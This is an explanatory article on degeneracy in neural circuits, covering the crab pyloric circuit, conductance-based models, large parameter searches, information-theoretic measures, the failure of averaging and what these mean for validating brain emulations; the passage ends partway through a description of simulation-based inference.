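# Degeneracy in neural circuits: why matching behaviour does not identify the mechanism that produces it

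## A small crab circuit, and what emulating a brain means

In neuroscience, degeneracy means that structurally different parts or parameter settings produce the same output, within a stated tolerance. Much of the evidence for it comes from the stomatogastric ganglion (STG), a cluster of about 26 to 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Degeneracy also matters to researchers who hope to reproduce whole brains in computers, because they will need a way to tell whether a copy uses the same mechanisms as the original or only behaves like it. If quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, matching behaviour leaves that question at least partly open.

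### How a neuron gets its voltage

A neuron's membrane separates electric charge, which creates a voltage across it. At rest, the inside of the cell is usually some tens of millivolts negative relative to the outside. Ion channels are proteins that form pores in the membrane. Many types pass mainly one kind of charged atom, such as sodium, potassium or calcium, and many open or close as the voltage changes. The current through open channels changes the voltage in turn. This feedback loop produces spikes, the brief voltage jumps that most neurons use to signal. In some neurons it also produces bursts, which are runs of spikes separated by silence.

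Neurons influence one another at synapses. At a chemical synapse, one neuron releases a transmitter, which opens channels in the next cell. The synapse is inhibitory if this makes the next cell less likely to fire. At an electrical synapse, current flows from cell to cell through pores that join them.

Conductance measures how easily current passes. The maximal conductance of a channel type is what it can pass when fully open, and it depends on how densely the cell has packed those channels into its membrane. A conductance-based model puts all this into equations, in a form that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley introduced in the 1950s. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, use it for the neurons of the STG. With the synaptic currents written out, each cell obeys

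$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I_e - \sum_i I_i - \sum_s I_s$$

$$I_i = \bar g_i\, m_i^{p_i}\, h_i^{q_i}\,(V - E_i), \qquad I_s = \bar g_s\, s\,(V - E_s)$$

Here $V$ is the cell's voltage, $t$ is time, and $C$ is the capacitance, the charge needed to change the voltage by one unit. $I_e$ is any current that an experimenter injects. $I_i$ is the current through channel type $i$, and $\bar g_i$ is that type's maximal conductance. The variable $m_i$ gives the state of the channel's activation gates, which open it, and $h_i$ gives the state of its inactivation gates, which close it. Both variables range from 0 to 1. There are $p_i$ activation gates and $q_i$ inactivation gates. $E_i$ is the reversal potential, the voltage at which the current through that channel changes direction. In the synaptic term, $\bar g_s$ is the strength of the synapse, $s$ is a variable between 0 and 1 that rises with the voltage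 of the sending neuron, and $E_s$ is the synapse's reversal potential.

Gates take time to move. Each follows an equation of the type

$$\tau_m(V)\frac{dm}{dt} = m_\infty(V) - m$$

so that $m$ drifts towards a target $m_\infty$, which depends on the voltage, at a pace that the time constant $\tau_m$ sets. Fast gates make spikes. Slower processes, among them the build-up of calcium inside the cell, help to time the bursts.

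A small calculation shows how the terms combine and why it is hard to infer a mechanism from a voltage. Fournier and colleagues set the reversal potential of sodium at +30 mV and that of potassium at −80 mV, and give each cell a capacitance of 1 nanofarad. Suppose a cell is at −50 mV, with 0.01 microsiemens of sodium conductance and 0.02 of potassium conductance open, and no other currents. The sodium current is 0.01 × (−50 − 30) = −0.8 nanoamperes and the potassium current is 0.02 × (−50 + 80) = +0.6. Their sum is −0.2, and because the equation has a minus sign, the voltage rises by 0.2 mV per millisecond. If four times as much sodium conductance and five times as much potassium conductance were open, the currents would be −3.2 and +3.0, and the voltage would rise at the same rate.

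Agreement at one instant proves little, because the voltage then changes, the gates move, and these two cells would soon behave differently unless their other channels made up the difference. But the voltage depends only on the sum of the currents, and many different combinations of currents give the same sum.

### The pyloric circuit

The STG contains central pattern generators, which are self-organized circuits that can generate rhythmic motor output without rhythmic input (Fyon, Franci and colleagues, 2026, *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators with fixed connectivity*). Such circuits coordinate walking, breathing and digestion in many animals. The ganglion produces two rhythms, which move two regions of the stomach. The fast pyloric rhythm has a period of about one second, and the slower gastric mill rhythm has a period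 of roughly 5 to 15 seconds (Otopalik, Lane and colleagues, 2017, *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*). Nearly everything that follows concerns the pyloric rhythm.

Four types of neuron form its core. The anterior burster (AB) is a single cell. Strong electrical synapses connect it to two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons, so the three fire together and act as the pacemaker. One lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and several pyloric (PY) neurons fire after them. Otopalik and colleagues count five PY neurons in the crab *Cancer borealis*, though other descriptions of the crab circuit give three to five.

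The neurons burst in a fixed order, with PD first, then LP, then PY. AB bursts together with PD, and the two inhibit LP and PY, which fall silent. When the pacemaker's burst ends, the inhibition fades and LP and PY rebound into bursts of their own. LP recovers first, partly because the inhibition reaching PY is slower. PY then starts to burst and inhibits LP, and soon the pacemaker bursts again. The chemical synapses among these cells are all inhibitory, so the circuit makes its rhythm from pacemaking, inhibition and recovery.

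Fournier and colleagues model the circuit with three cells. One stands for AB and both PD neurons, one for LP, and one for all the PY neurons. Each cell has nine currents, and seven chemical synapses connect the cells, which gives 27 maximal conductances inside the cells and seven between them. These 34 numbers fully specify a model, because everything else (reversal potentials, capacitance, the behaviour of the gates) is the same in every model. Each cell is a single electrical compartment, so the model leaves out the branching shape of real neurons. It also leaves out any differences among the PY neurons.

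The circuit suits a study of how mechanism relates to output partly because it is small. Eve Marder's laboratory at Brandeis University adds that its neurons are large and easy to record from, and that their connectivity is established. Each type can also be recognised in every animal, which allows comparisons between animals that are possible in almost no part of a mammalian brain. A researcher can measure a channel in the LP neurons of two crabs and know that any difference is between the animals, not the result of mistaking one cell type for another.

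The circuit's wiring has been known for decades. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with an estimate of the size of each connection, and the encyclopedia article *Stomatogastric Nervous System* describes this system's connectome as one of the earliest for any circuit. The map provides only part of what the model needs. It shows which of the seven synapses exist and perhaps roughly how strong they are, but it gives no information about the 27 conductances inside the cells.

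The same article reports that the isolated circuits produce patterns almost identical to those in the living animal. This similarity matters because if the rhythm were an artefact of dissection, we could learn little about crabs from a model that matched it. Researchers can record from a ganglion in a dish, apply drugs to it and inject current into it in ways they can't with a crab on the sea floor.

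Lastly, experimenters can measure the output with unusual precision. The axons of PD, LP and PY leave the ganglion along nerves, and *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, a study of the crab circuit, describes how simultaneous recordings from three of these nerves readily separate the spikes of the three types. From the spike times a researcher gets the period, which is the time from the start of one PD burst to the start of the next. The duty cycle of a neuron is the length of its burst divided by the period. Its phase is the point in the cycle at which it starts or stops, counted from the start of the PD burst:

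$$\text{duty cycle} = \frac{\text{burst duration}}{\text{period}}, \qquad \text{phase} = \frac{t_{\text{start or stop}} - t_{\text{PD start}}}{\text{period}}$$

Fournier and colleagues set a target rhythm of one cycle per second for their models, with PD active for 20 per cent of the cycle and LP and PY for 25 per cent each. LP was to start half a cycle after PD, and PY three-quarters of a cycle after PD. In a model that met these targets exactly, PD would fire for the first fifth of each second, LP from 0.5 to 0.75 seconds, and PY from 0.75 seconds to the end.

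Even with exact measurements, any claim that two circuits produce the same rhythm depends on how much difference we tolerate between them, and a stricter limit would admit fewer circuits. To judge whether a disturbed model was still "pyloric", Fournier and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,200 traces labelled by hand with the help of STG experimentalists. They estimated its error rate at around 2 to 3 per cent.

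### Emulation, simulation, and knowing which one has been built

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Given the same inputs and initial conditions, a simulation matches its target's outputs but does not necessarily reproduce the internal causal dynamics behind them. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing those dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons. The report calls an emulation of a brain a whole brain emulation only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the brain's neurons.

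Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would draw on the stored memory or report that there was none. They attribute the failure to an information bottleneck, because a diary contains far less information than is needed to specify its writer's brain.

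The diary model is a fairly easy case, because further questioning would eventually expose it, at least to someone who knows what happened in that childhood. The pyloric circuit is harder. An experimenter can record the complete output of its neurons for as long as the tissue lives and may still be unable to tell which conductances produced it.

The phrase "at a chosen level of biophysical detail" matters because the choice of level can decide whether a model counts as an emulation. Two models of the STG can have neurons that burst at the same times but conductances that differ severalfold. Both may qualify as emulations of the same ganglion if the chosen level is which neuron fires when, but at most one can be right at the level of ion channels. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a companion to the report, Schons (2025) sets demanding minimum requirements for what he calls a biologically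 faithful emulation. They include a verified wiring diagram of all neurons, neurons with several electrical compartments, growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulatory systems and a virtual body. None of the STG models here would meet them, and Schons writes that no existing brain model should count as fully biologically accurate. He calls his list a working definition, since no official one exists.

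A model can have all the required ingredients and still be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate, quantitative question of how well the model's predictions match a biological reference. Validating an emulation means answering that question with evidence that a sceptic could accept. The evidence must establish that the outputs match and that they match for the right reasons. Comparing outputs tests directly whether they match, but whether they match for the right reasons can only be inferred from the comparison.

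The report describes two current ways to test a model. Researchers can compare its activity with neural recordings that they held back when they fitted it. They have to hold some back because they use the same kind of recording both to set the model's parameters and to test it. They can also place the model in a simulated or robotic body, feed it sensory input, and compare its movements with the animal's. Some researchers also check individual circuits. Philip Shiu, one of the report's co-authors, and his colleagues modelled more than 127,000 fruit fly neurons and, as Schons recounts, tested the model against feeding and grooming circuits already known from real flies. Zanichelli and colleagues name the lack of standardized evaluation criteria as one of the field's main problems, and they want tests to include embodied behaviour and responses to controlled disturbances as well as predictions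 of activity.

Two findings about small rhythmic circuits bear on what such tests could show. The first is that circuits with different parameters can produce the same output. Fournier and colleagues built 100 models of the pyloric circuit that all produce its rhythm, although their maximal conductances vary many-fold, and an earlier search through more than 20 million model circuits found the same thing on a far larger scale. A recording of the rhythm may therefore not be enough to determine the conductances. The second is that a circuit can change its output without any change in wiring, because neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the properties of neurons and synapses, can switch it from one pattern to another. Fyon and colleagues did this in simulation, switching a four-legged gait from gallop to trot while keeping every connection in place. Even a complete map of the connections may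 therefore not be enough to predict the rhythm.

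## Degeneracy defined, and told apart from redundancy

Geneticists used the word "degeneracy" before neuroscientists did. The genetic code has 64 three-letter codons, and 61 of them stand for only 20 amino acids, so most amino acids have several codons. UUA and CUG, for example, both stand for leucine. Similarly, in the immune system, differently built antibodies can bind the same target. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, treat these as the well-known cases of degeneracy, which they define as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. They argue that degeneracy occurs at every level of biology from genes to populations, and that it is both necessary for natural selection and an inevitable result of it.

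The two leucine codons also show why a difference in structure can matter when the output is the same. If a mutation changes the middle letter from U to A, UUA becomes UAA, which ends the protein early, while CUG becomes CAG, which codes for a different amino acid, glutamine. The same mutation would have the same effect on two copies of one codon.

Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, credits Edelman with extending the idea of degeneracy to neuroscience and calls Eve Marder's work on the pyloric circuit an excellent example.

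### A definition with the choices left visible

Edelman and Gally's wording leaves open how different the structures have to be and how similar the outputs. Fyon and colleagues give a formal version for neurons. Write a neuron's dynamics as $\dot x = f(x, \theta)$, where $x$ is its state (the voltage and the gates) and $\theta$ is its list of parameters, such as the maximal conductances. Let $x(\cdot\,;\theta)$ stand for the whole course of activity that the parameters $\theta$ produce. The dynamics are degenerate with respect to an equivalence relation $\sim$ if there are two settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ for which

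$$\|\theta - \theta'\| \gg 0 \quad \text{and} \quad x(\cdot\,;\theta) \sim x(\cdot\,;\theta')$$

Applying the definition requires choosing an equivalence relation, which is a rule that sorts things into classes. Fyon and colleagues suggest using similarity in frequency, firing pattern or duty cycle. The sign $\gg$ means that the settings are far apart, without specifying how far. Researchers tend to report the spread as a multiple, such as a fivefold range in a conductance.

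There is a small technical catch, which is that "similar" does not sort things into classes. Take three circuits with periods of 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05 seconds and a tolerance of 0.05. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first does not match the third. The usual way out is to compare every circuit with one fixed target $O^*$ and collect those that come close enough:

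$$S_\varepsilon = \{\theta : d(O(\theta), O^*) \le \varepsilon\}$$

Here $O(\theta)$ is the output, $d$ measures how far it lies from the target, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The settings whose output lies within $\varepsilon$ of the target form the solution set. With a target of 1.00 seconds, all three circuits belong to it, although the outputs of two members can differ by as much as $2\varepsilon$. A stricter tolerance can only shrink the set, and one has to check for each circuit whether settings that lie far apart survive.

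### Measuring how far parts overlap

The definition above compares complete settings of a system. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, look inside a single system and measure how far its parts overlap in their effects on the output. Their basic quantity is mutual information,

$$MI(X;O) = H(X) + H(O) - H(X,O)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $O$. It has the same value in both directions, so by itself it can't show whether $X$ drives $O$, or $O$ drives $X$, or something else drives both. Tononi and colleagues therefore inject random noise into a chosen group of parts and measure how much information the output then carries about that group. A superscript $P$, for perturbation,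 marks the result. For a system of $n$ parts, redundancy and degeneracy are

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} MI^P(X_i;O) - MI^P(X;O)$$

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\langle MI^P(X^k;O)\rangle - \frac{k}{n}\,MI^P(X;O)\right]$$

$R$ is the sum of the information each part conveys separately, minus the information the whole system conveys. In the formula for $D$, the angle brackets denote the average information carried by groups of $k$ parts. A group would carry $k/n$ of the whole system's information if information grew in proportion to size. $D$ is the difference between the average and this proportional share, summed over all group sizes. It is large when small groups carry much more than their share.

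We can try this out with three light switches. We perturb a switch by setting it with a coin toss and leaving the others alone. The output is the state of the lamps. In the first wiring, each switch has its own lamp. In the second, all three switches flip the same lamp, as on a staircase. In the third, switch 1 flips lamp A, switch 2 flips lamp B, and switch 3 flips both.

| Wiring | Information from 1, 2 and 3 switches (bits) | Redundancy $R$ | Degeneracy $D$ |
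|---|---|---|---|
| Own lamps | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One shared lamp | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two overlapping lamps | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the third wiring, any two switches can produce all four lamp states, so a pair conveys as much as all three. Redundancy is 3 − 2 = 1, and degeneracy is (1 − 2/3) + (2 − 4/3) + (2 − 2) = 1.

According to Tononi and colleagues, degeneracy is low when the parts act independently or are merely redundant, and high when different parts can affect the output in similar ways but also have independent effects. The switches only partly fit this pattern. Independent switches score zero, but three exact copies on one lamp score as high as the overlapping design. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, write that the terms of $D$ cancel out in a fully redundant system, but in this example they do not. The expected order appears with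 a fourth switch. Four switches on one lamp have a degeneracy of 1.5, while adding a second switch for lamp A to the two-lamp design gives about 1.83, with a lower redundancy (2 against 3). With only two parts, $D$ is always half of $R$, so it adds no information. A degeneracy score therefore means little without the redundancy score. Even $R$ is a net figure, as Paclet and Duprat point out, because information that appears only when parts act together is subtracted from it.

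### Kidneys, PD neurons and channel mixtures

The two kidneys are about as close to redundancy as the body gets. They are copies of the same organ, and a healthy person can live with one. But they are redundant only if the output is keeping waste in the blood at a safe level. If the output is the maximum amount of blood they can filter in an hour, each kidney adds to the total and neither is a spare. They also share weaknesses, so a poison that damages one will usually damage the other.

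The two PD neurons of the pyloric circuit are a similar case: they are the same type of cell, burst together and inhibit the same followers. AB, their partner in the pacemaker, also inhibits these followers, LP and PY, but it is a different type of cell. Its synapses are fast and use glutamate, as *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes, while the PD neurons' synapses use acetylcholine and act more slowly. If the output is the silencing of the followers, AB and PD are degenerate, because they are different structures that contribute to the same result. A drug that blocked only the glutamate synapses would spare the PD neurons' share of the inhibition.

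PD neurons from two crabs can produce the same burst with quite different mixtures of ion channels, which is degeneracy by Fyon and colleagues' definition. But neither mixture is a backup for the other, because a cell has only one mixture at a time. The switch calculation does not apply to the pair, because it concerns parts that act within one system. It could apply inside one of the cells, for example if two types of potassium channel both help to end the burst.

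This matters for robustness, the ability to maintain an output despite a disturbance. The review *Degeneracy* argues that degeneracy is an effective way to make a biological system robust. That is plausible for overlapping parts inside one system, but it doesn't follow for alternatives spread across individuals. Each crab's mixture might fail easily as the water warms, but at a different temperature from the others. This variation would give the population some protection without protecting any single animal. Robustness can also arise without degeneracy, from identical spare parts or a wide safety margin.

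Degeneracy is related to what philosophers call multiple realizability, the idea that several kinds of physical state can realize one kind of mental state. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that pain cannot be identical to one kind of brain state, because creatures with very different nervous systems, such as humans and octopuses, could both be in pain. Degeneracy concerns a measurable output within a tolerance, often in two members of the same species, and involves no theory of what a mental state is, so finding it in crabs does not settle whether a computer could have a mind. The two PD neurons are a good example of degeneracy but a doubtful one of multiple realization, because one could reply that both cells work in the same way with different settings. Lawrence Shapiro has raised this kind of objection, arguing that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are hardly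 two different ways of pulling a cork.

### Which output, and how close

Paclet and Duprat give an example from the control of movement. One setting of a spinal circuit bends the elbow by 43 degrees, and another bends it by 47. The two settings may count as equivalent if the output is defined as the size of the movement, but not if it is defined as the exact timing of the motor neurons' firing.

In a 2025 preprint, Pugliese and colleagues built a 4,604-neuron model of the fruit fly's walking circuit from its connectome, then pruned it to find the smallest part that still produced a walking rhythm. This left 148 neurons: the one they stimulated, the 144 motor neurons and three interneurons (neurons that connect other neurons). Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, took the released model and asked how many other small circuits could also produce the rhythm. They scored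 each candidate by the average loss in the motor neurons' oscillation score, which runs from 0 to 1, over 32 random draws of the model's parameters that their search had not used. The table identifies interneurons by their index numbers in the model.

| Interneurons kept | Average loss | Within 0.05 | Within 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 277, 617, 1167 (the published circuit) | 0.017 | yes | yes |
| 277, 617, 86 | 0.078 | no | yes |
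| A different set of four | 0.090 | no | yes |
| 277, 617, 1221 | 0.912 | no | no |

At a tolerance of 0.05, the published circuit was the only minimal circuit that Mahdavi and colleagues found and verified. At 0.10, there were at least three, each with 148 or 149 neurons. They conclude that degeneracy depends on the tolerance as well as the circuit.

The last row shows that, in the model, neuron 86 can take over most of neuron 1167's function, even though the two are different types. Neuron 1221 is useless as a replacement, although it is the same type as 1167 and is its partner on the other side of the body. Someone who inferred redundancy from matching cell types would have wrongly chosen 1221.

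The uniqueness result at 0.05 has limits. Mahdavi and colleagues did not try all of the nearly 15 billion ways to choose three interneurons from the 4,459 available. Another of their searches, also with a tolerance of 0.05, found a larger circuit of ten interneurons that did not include 1167, though they did not run the same final check on it. The result also depends on averaging across draws. The published circuit lost 0.332 in its worst draw, so it too would fail if every draw had to stay within 0.05.

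Mahdavi and colleagues also changed the output and kept everything else fixed. One search had to preserve the average oscillation of the active motor neurons, and the other had to preserve only the number of motor neurons that oscillated. The two solutions had 11 different interneurons between them and shared three. The second task was much easier because about one oscillating motor neuron was enough to pass, so the comparison shows that the choice of output matters but gives a poor idea of how much. These results come from a simulation, and Mahdavi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not establish what a fly needs to walk.

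### How far the word stretches

Paclet and Duprat propose building this dependence into the concept. They treat degeneracy as a relation between a system, an output and a disturbance, and compare it to solubility, which a substance has only relative to a solvent. They also propose that the amount of degeneracy varies across parameter space. To measure it near one setting that produces the behaviour, one would group the parameters into a few blocks, apply strong noise to one block and weak noise to the rest, and estimate how much information about the first block reaches the output. Repeating this for the other blocks and their combinations gives a value of $D$ for the neighbourhood of that setting. Repeating the whole procedure at other settings would yield a map of degeneracy instead of one number.

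The proposal is untested. Paclet and Duprat call their article conceptual and report no new measurements, although they predict, for example, that degeneracy should fall during fatigue while the movement still looks normal. They acknowledge that the value would change with the size of the noise and with how researchers draw the blocks, and they want researchers to state the noise levels. Two laboratories that made these choices differently could not compare their numbers.

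The people who complain that the term is too loose are mostly people who use it. Paclet and Duprat observe that no two groups of motor neurons are identical, so if any structural difference is enough, nearly everything in biology meets the structural half of the definition. Whether a system counts as degenerate or redundant also depends on the level of description. Paclet and Duprat discuss a 2024 review in which Albantakis and colleagues consider a neuron with four inputs. If each input can make the neuron fire by itself, they call the inputs redundant. If the inputs are weaker and unequal, so that only certain combinations work, they call those combinations degenerate. The two cases differ only in the strengths of the synapses, so someone who counted just the cell bodies as structure would have to call both redundant. According to Paclet and Duprat, Goaillard and Marder proposed in 2021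 that most cases researchers had called redundant or degenerate should be called "functional overlap", where two elements share a function and each also has effects of its own. There are also older terms. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* lists "distributed redundancy", "functional redundancy" and "extrinsic buffering" among the names in use for the same thing.

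These critics accept that different structures can produce the same output, but disagree about how much evidence the word "degeneracy" should require. Paclet and Duprat would call a set of solutions degenerate only if the solutions also diverge in some condition for which nobody selected them. By that standard, the search through 20 million pyloric circuits did not demonstrate degeneracy, because it ran each circuit in a single condition. Under Edelman and Gally's definition, which includes no such test, the search found degeneracy on a very large scale.

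## Millions of model circuits, one rhythm

Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder published their search through 20 million model pyloric circuits in 2004. They wanted to know how precisely an animal must set its synapses and ion channels to get a working rhythm. Modellers usually tuned a conductance-based model by hand until it behaved as they wanted, which gave them one working setting but didn't show how many others existed. Prinz and colleagues instead simulated every circuit on a grid of settings and counted the ones that worked.

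### Building the grid

The model Prinz and colleagues used had the same three cells and seven synapses as the one Fournier and colleagues used later, but each cell had eight conductances instead of nine. This gave the model 31 parameters. Testing every combination of just two values per parameter would require more than two billion circuits, so Prinz and colleagues first chose a few versions of each cell and then combined them.

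The cells came from a database of almost 1.7 million model neurons, which Prinz, Cyrus Billimoria and Marder had built a year earlier by varying the eight conductances independently. For the pacemaker, the team looked for neurons that burst without input, with a period of 1 to 2 seconds and a duty cycle of 0.3 to 0.4, among other criteria. Nine qualified, and the team kept five. LP and PY candidates had to be silent or fire slowly on their own and to rebound from inhibition with a burst of at least five spikes. After a weak inhibitory input, an LP model had to fire again within 250 milliseconds, and a PY model after 300 to 500 milliseconds. The team picked five of the 31 LP candidates and six of the 57 PY candidates, aiming for variety. Sodium conductance, for example, varies fourfold among the five pacemakers and fivefold among the six PY cells.

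Each synapse could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens (nS). At 0 the synapse is absent, and at 100 it is strong enough to hold the receiving cell close to the synapse's reversal potential. The three synapses onto PY, from AB, PD and LP, could also have a strength of 1 nS, so they had six possible values and the other four had five. The number of circuits is therefore

$$\underbrace{5 \times 5 \times 6}_{\text{cells}} \times \underbrace{5^4 \times 6^3}_{\text{synapses}} = 150 \times 135{,}000 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

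It took several months to simulate them all on a cluster of computers.

### Which circuits passed

Prinz and colleagues began with a loose test of the order of events only. In every cycle, the pacemaker had to stop before LP started, and LP had to start before PY started and stop before PY stopped. The test was passed by 4,047,375 circuits, or 20 per cent of the grid, which the team called "pyloric-like".

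For a tighter test, they used recordings from 99 lobsters (*Homarus americanus*). They measured 15 features of each animal's rhythm, including the period, the burst durations, the gaps between bursts, the duty cycles and the phases. A model circuit passed if all 15 of its features lay within two standard deviations of the lobsters' means. Five of the ranges follow.

| Feature | Mean | Standard deviation | Accepted range |
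|---|---|---|---|
| Period (seconds) | 1.509 | 0.279 | 0.952 to 2.067 |
| PD duty cycle | 0.385 | 0.040 | 0.305 to 0.464 |
| LP start phase | 0.533 | 0.054 | 0.426 to 0.640 |
| PY start phase | 0.758 | 0.060 | 0.638 to 0.877 |
| Gap from LP end to PY start (seconds) | −0.061 | 0.060 | −0.181 to 0.059 |

The last mean is negative because PY usually starts before LP has stopped.

Of the pyloric-like circuits, 452,516 passed, which is 11 per cent of them and 2.2 per cent of the grid. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and some lacked one or more of the seven synapses. Prinz and colleagues warn against calling such synapses redundant, because they used only cells that behave regularly in isolation, and a synapse that looks unnecessary might keep a more erratic cell in rhythm.

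The test is strict enough that some of the 99 real lobsters would probably have failed it. If the features follow a bell curve, about one animal in twenty will fall outside the range for any given feature. But the longest accepted period is more than twice the shortest, so two circuits can both pass even if their rhythms don't look much alike.

The team therefore chose three of the successful circuits as references, one fast, one medium and one slow, and collected every circuit that differed from a reference by less than 10 per cent on all 15 features. The fast group had 534 members, the medium group 633 and the slow group 207. Each group still included every version of the LP and PY cells, and most of the synapses covered their full range of strengths. However, the three groups contained different subsets of the five pacemaker versions, because the pacemaker's own period largely sets the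 period of the circuit. The timing of the rhythm therefore gives some information about the pacemaker cell, but very little about most of the synapses.

### The circuits that failed

About 98 per cent of the grid, or 19.8 million circuits, failed the tighter test. In some, a cell fell silent or fired without pause. In others, the bursts were irregular, PY burst only every other cycle, or PY burst before LP. Prinz and colleagues could sometimes trace a failure to the synapses. In two circuits where PY burst before LP, the pacemaker's inhibition of LP was mostly slow and its inhibition of PY mostly fast, so PY recovered first. Many other failures had no obvious explanation. The team also compared five circuits with identical synaptic strengths but different cells. One was pyloric-like, and the other four each failed in a different way.

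So the parameters still matter despite degeneracy. A conductance may take almost any value across the working circuits, yet be able to vary very little once all the other conductances are fixed.

The synapse from LP to PY was nearly always weak in the circuits that passed, exceeding 3 nS in only 0.1 per cent of them and never exceeding 30 nS. This is probably because PY may start no more than 59 milliseconds after LP stops, and strong inhibition from LP would tend to delay it for longer. A researcher who had only the rhythm could therefore guess fairly safely that this synapse is weak, as it is in the real circuit. Several looser tendencies also agreed with experiments. The working circuits tended to have a strong fast synapse and a weak slow one from the pacemaker to LP, and a strong slow synapse from the pacemaker to PY. Nobody had built these preferences into the grid, so they are modest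 evidence that the model resembles the animal.

The figure of 2.2 per cent depends on which strengths the team put on the grid and how strict they made the test. They had also already discarded nearly all of the 1.7 million cells, so the figure is not the chance that a random circuit will work. In *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020) drew all 31 conductances at random from broad ranges. All three cells burst in only 174,000 of 18.5 million simulations, or less than 1 per cent, and bursting in all three cells is a much weaker requirement than a pyloric rhythm.

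Fournier and colleagues tested how much the conductances of a working circuit can change before it loses its rhythm. They changed the conductances of each of their 100 models by random amounts up to a chosen limit, a thousand times for each limit, and checked whether the rhythm survived. Every model was more sensitive to changes in the 27 conductances inside its cells than to changes in its seven synapses. This comparison is slightly unfair, because changing 27 values at once is a bigger disturbance than changing seven. But for two of the models they also varied just two conductances at a time, each between zero and twice its starting value. The rhythm survived in 49 to 61 per cent of the combinations when the two were the sodium and potassium conductances of one cell, and in 62 to 94 per cent when both were synaptic conductances. They caution that a circuit dominated by excitation might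 behave differently.

Goldman, Golowasch and colleagues (2001), in *Global Structure, Robustness, and Modulation of Neuronal Models*, had already varied five maximal conductances in a single model neuron and classified each resulting cell as silent, steadily firing or bursting. The cell kept its pattern when several conductances changed together in the right proportions, but relatively small changes in other combinations switched it to a different one. They confirmed some of the results in real STG neurons with a dynamic clamp, which measures a cell's voltage and injects the current that an extra conductance would pass.

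### Why the average of working cells may not work

To avoid tuning a model by hand, a modeller can average measurements from several animals and use those values in the model. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, tested this procedure on simulated cells, whose conductances they knew exactly. They gave 2,000 model neurons random values for five conductances and found 164 that fired one spike per burst. When they averaged each conductance over the 164 and built a neuron from the averages, it fired three spikes per burst.

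The table gives the sodium conductance and one of the potassium conductances for three of the one-spike cells and for the average cell, in millisiemens per square centimetre.

| Cell | Sodium | Potassium | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 2 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 3 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

To fire a second spike within a burst, a cell needs enough sodium current to start the spike and enough potassium current to bring the voltage back down after the first one. A cell that is short of either will fire only once. On a graph of sodium against potassium conductance, the one-spike cells therefore form an L, with one arm where sodium is low and another where potassium is low. The average of points from both arms falls between them, where both conductances are high enough for more spikes. Golowasch and colleagues built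 500 more cells with conductances within about one standard deviation of the average, and only 28 per cent fired one spike per burst.

A simpler example shows that the trouble comes from the shape of the solution set. Suppose that a system has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, that its output is their product, and that the target is 4 with a tolerance of 0.5. The settings (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1) all hit the target exactly. The average of (1, 4) and (4, 1) is (2.5, 2.5), which gives

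$$2.5 \times 2.5 = 6.25$$

and misses by a wide margin. If the output were the sum of the parameters and the target were 5, the same average would work perfectly. The solutions of $x + y = 5$ lie on a straight line, and an average of points on a straight line is also on the line. The solutions of $xy = 4$ lie on a curve, and the average of two points on it falls off the curve. Averaging the logarithms would give (2, 2), which does work, but only because this particular curve becomes straight on a logarithmic scale. In practice a modeller would have to know the shape of the solution set before choosing how to average.

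The average of several solutions is also a solution if the solution set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. The average can also fall inside a set that isn't convex. In the same model, averaging worked for the cells that fired two or more spikes per burst.

Among the one-spike cells, the sodium values and the potassium values each form a single group that tends towards low values. The L appears only when both values come from the same cell. A laboratory that measured sodium in one set of animals and potassium in another could not detect it, however accurate the measurements. A brain emulation built from data pooled this way might therefore fail even if every average were correct.

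### Mapping the solution set

Prinz and colleagues could find only solutions on their grid, and they had fixed the cells in advance. A finer grid over all 31 conductances, with five values for each, would require about $4.65 \times 10^{21}$ simulations, too many to run. Gonçalves and colleagues instead used simulation-based inference, in which a neural network is trained on simulations to identify which parameters could have produced a given output.

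The method is a kind of Bayesian inference. The researcher starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters before seeing any data, and updates it to a posterior, which is high for parameter settings that fit both the prior and the data. The standard calculation requires the probability of the data under each setting, which is usually impossible to compute for a simulator as complicated as a neural circuit model. Gonçalves and colleagues avoid this calculation as follows.

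1. They draw many parameter settings $\theta_j$ from the prior.
2. They simulate each one and reduce the result to a list of features $x_j$, such as the period and the burst durations.
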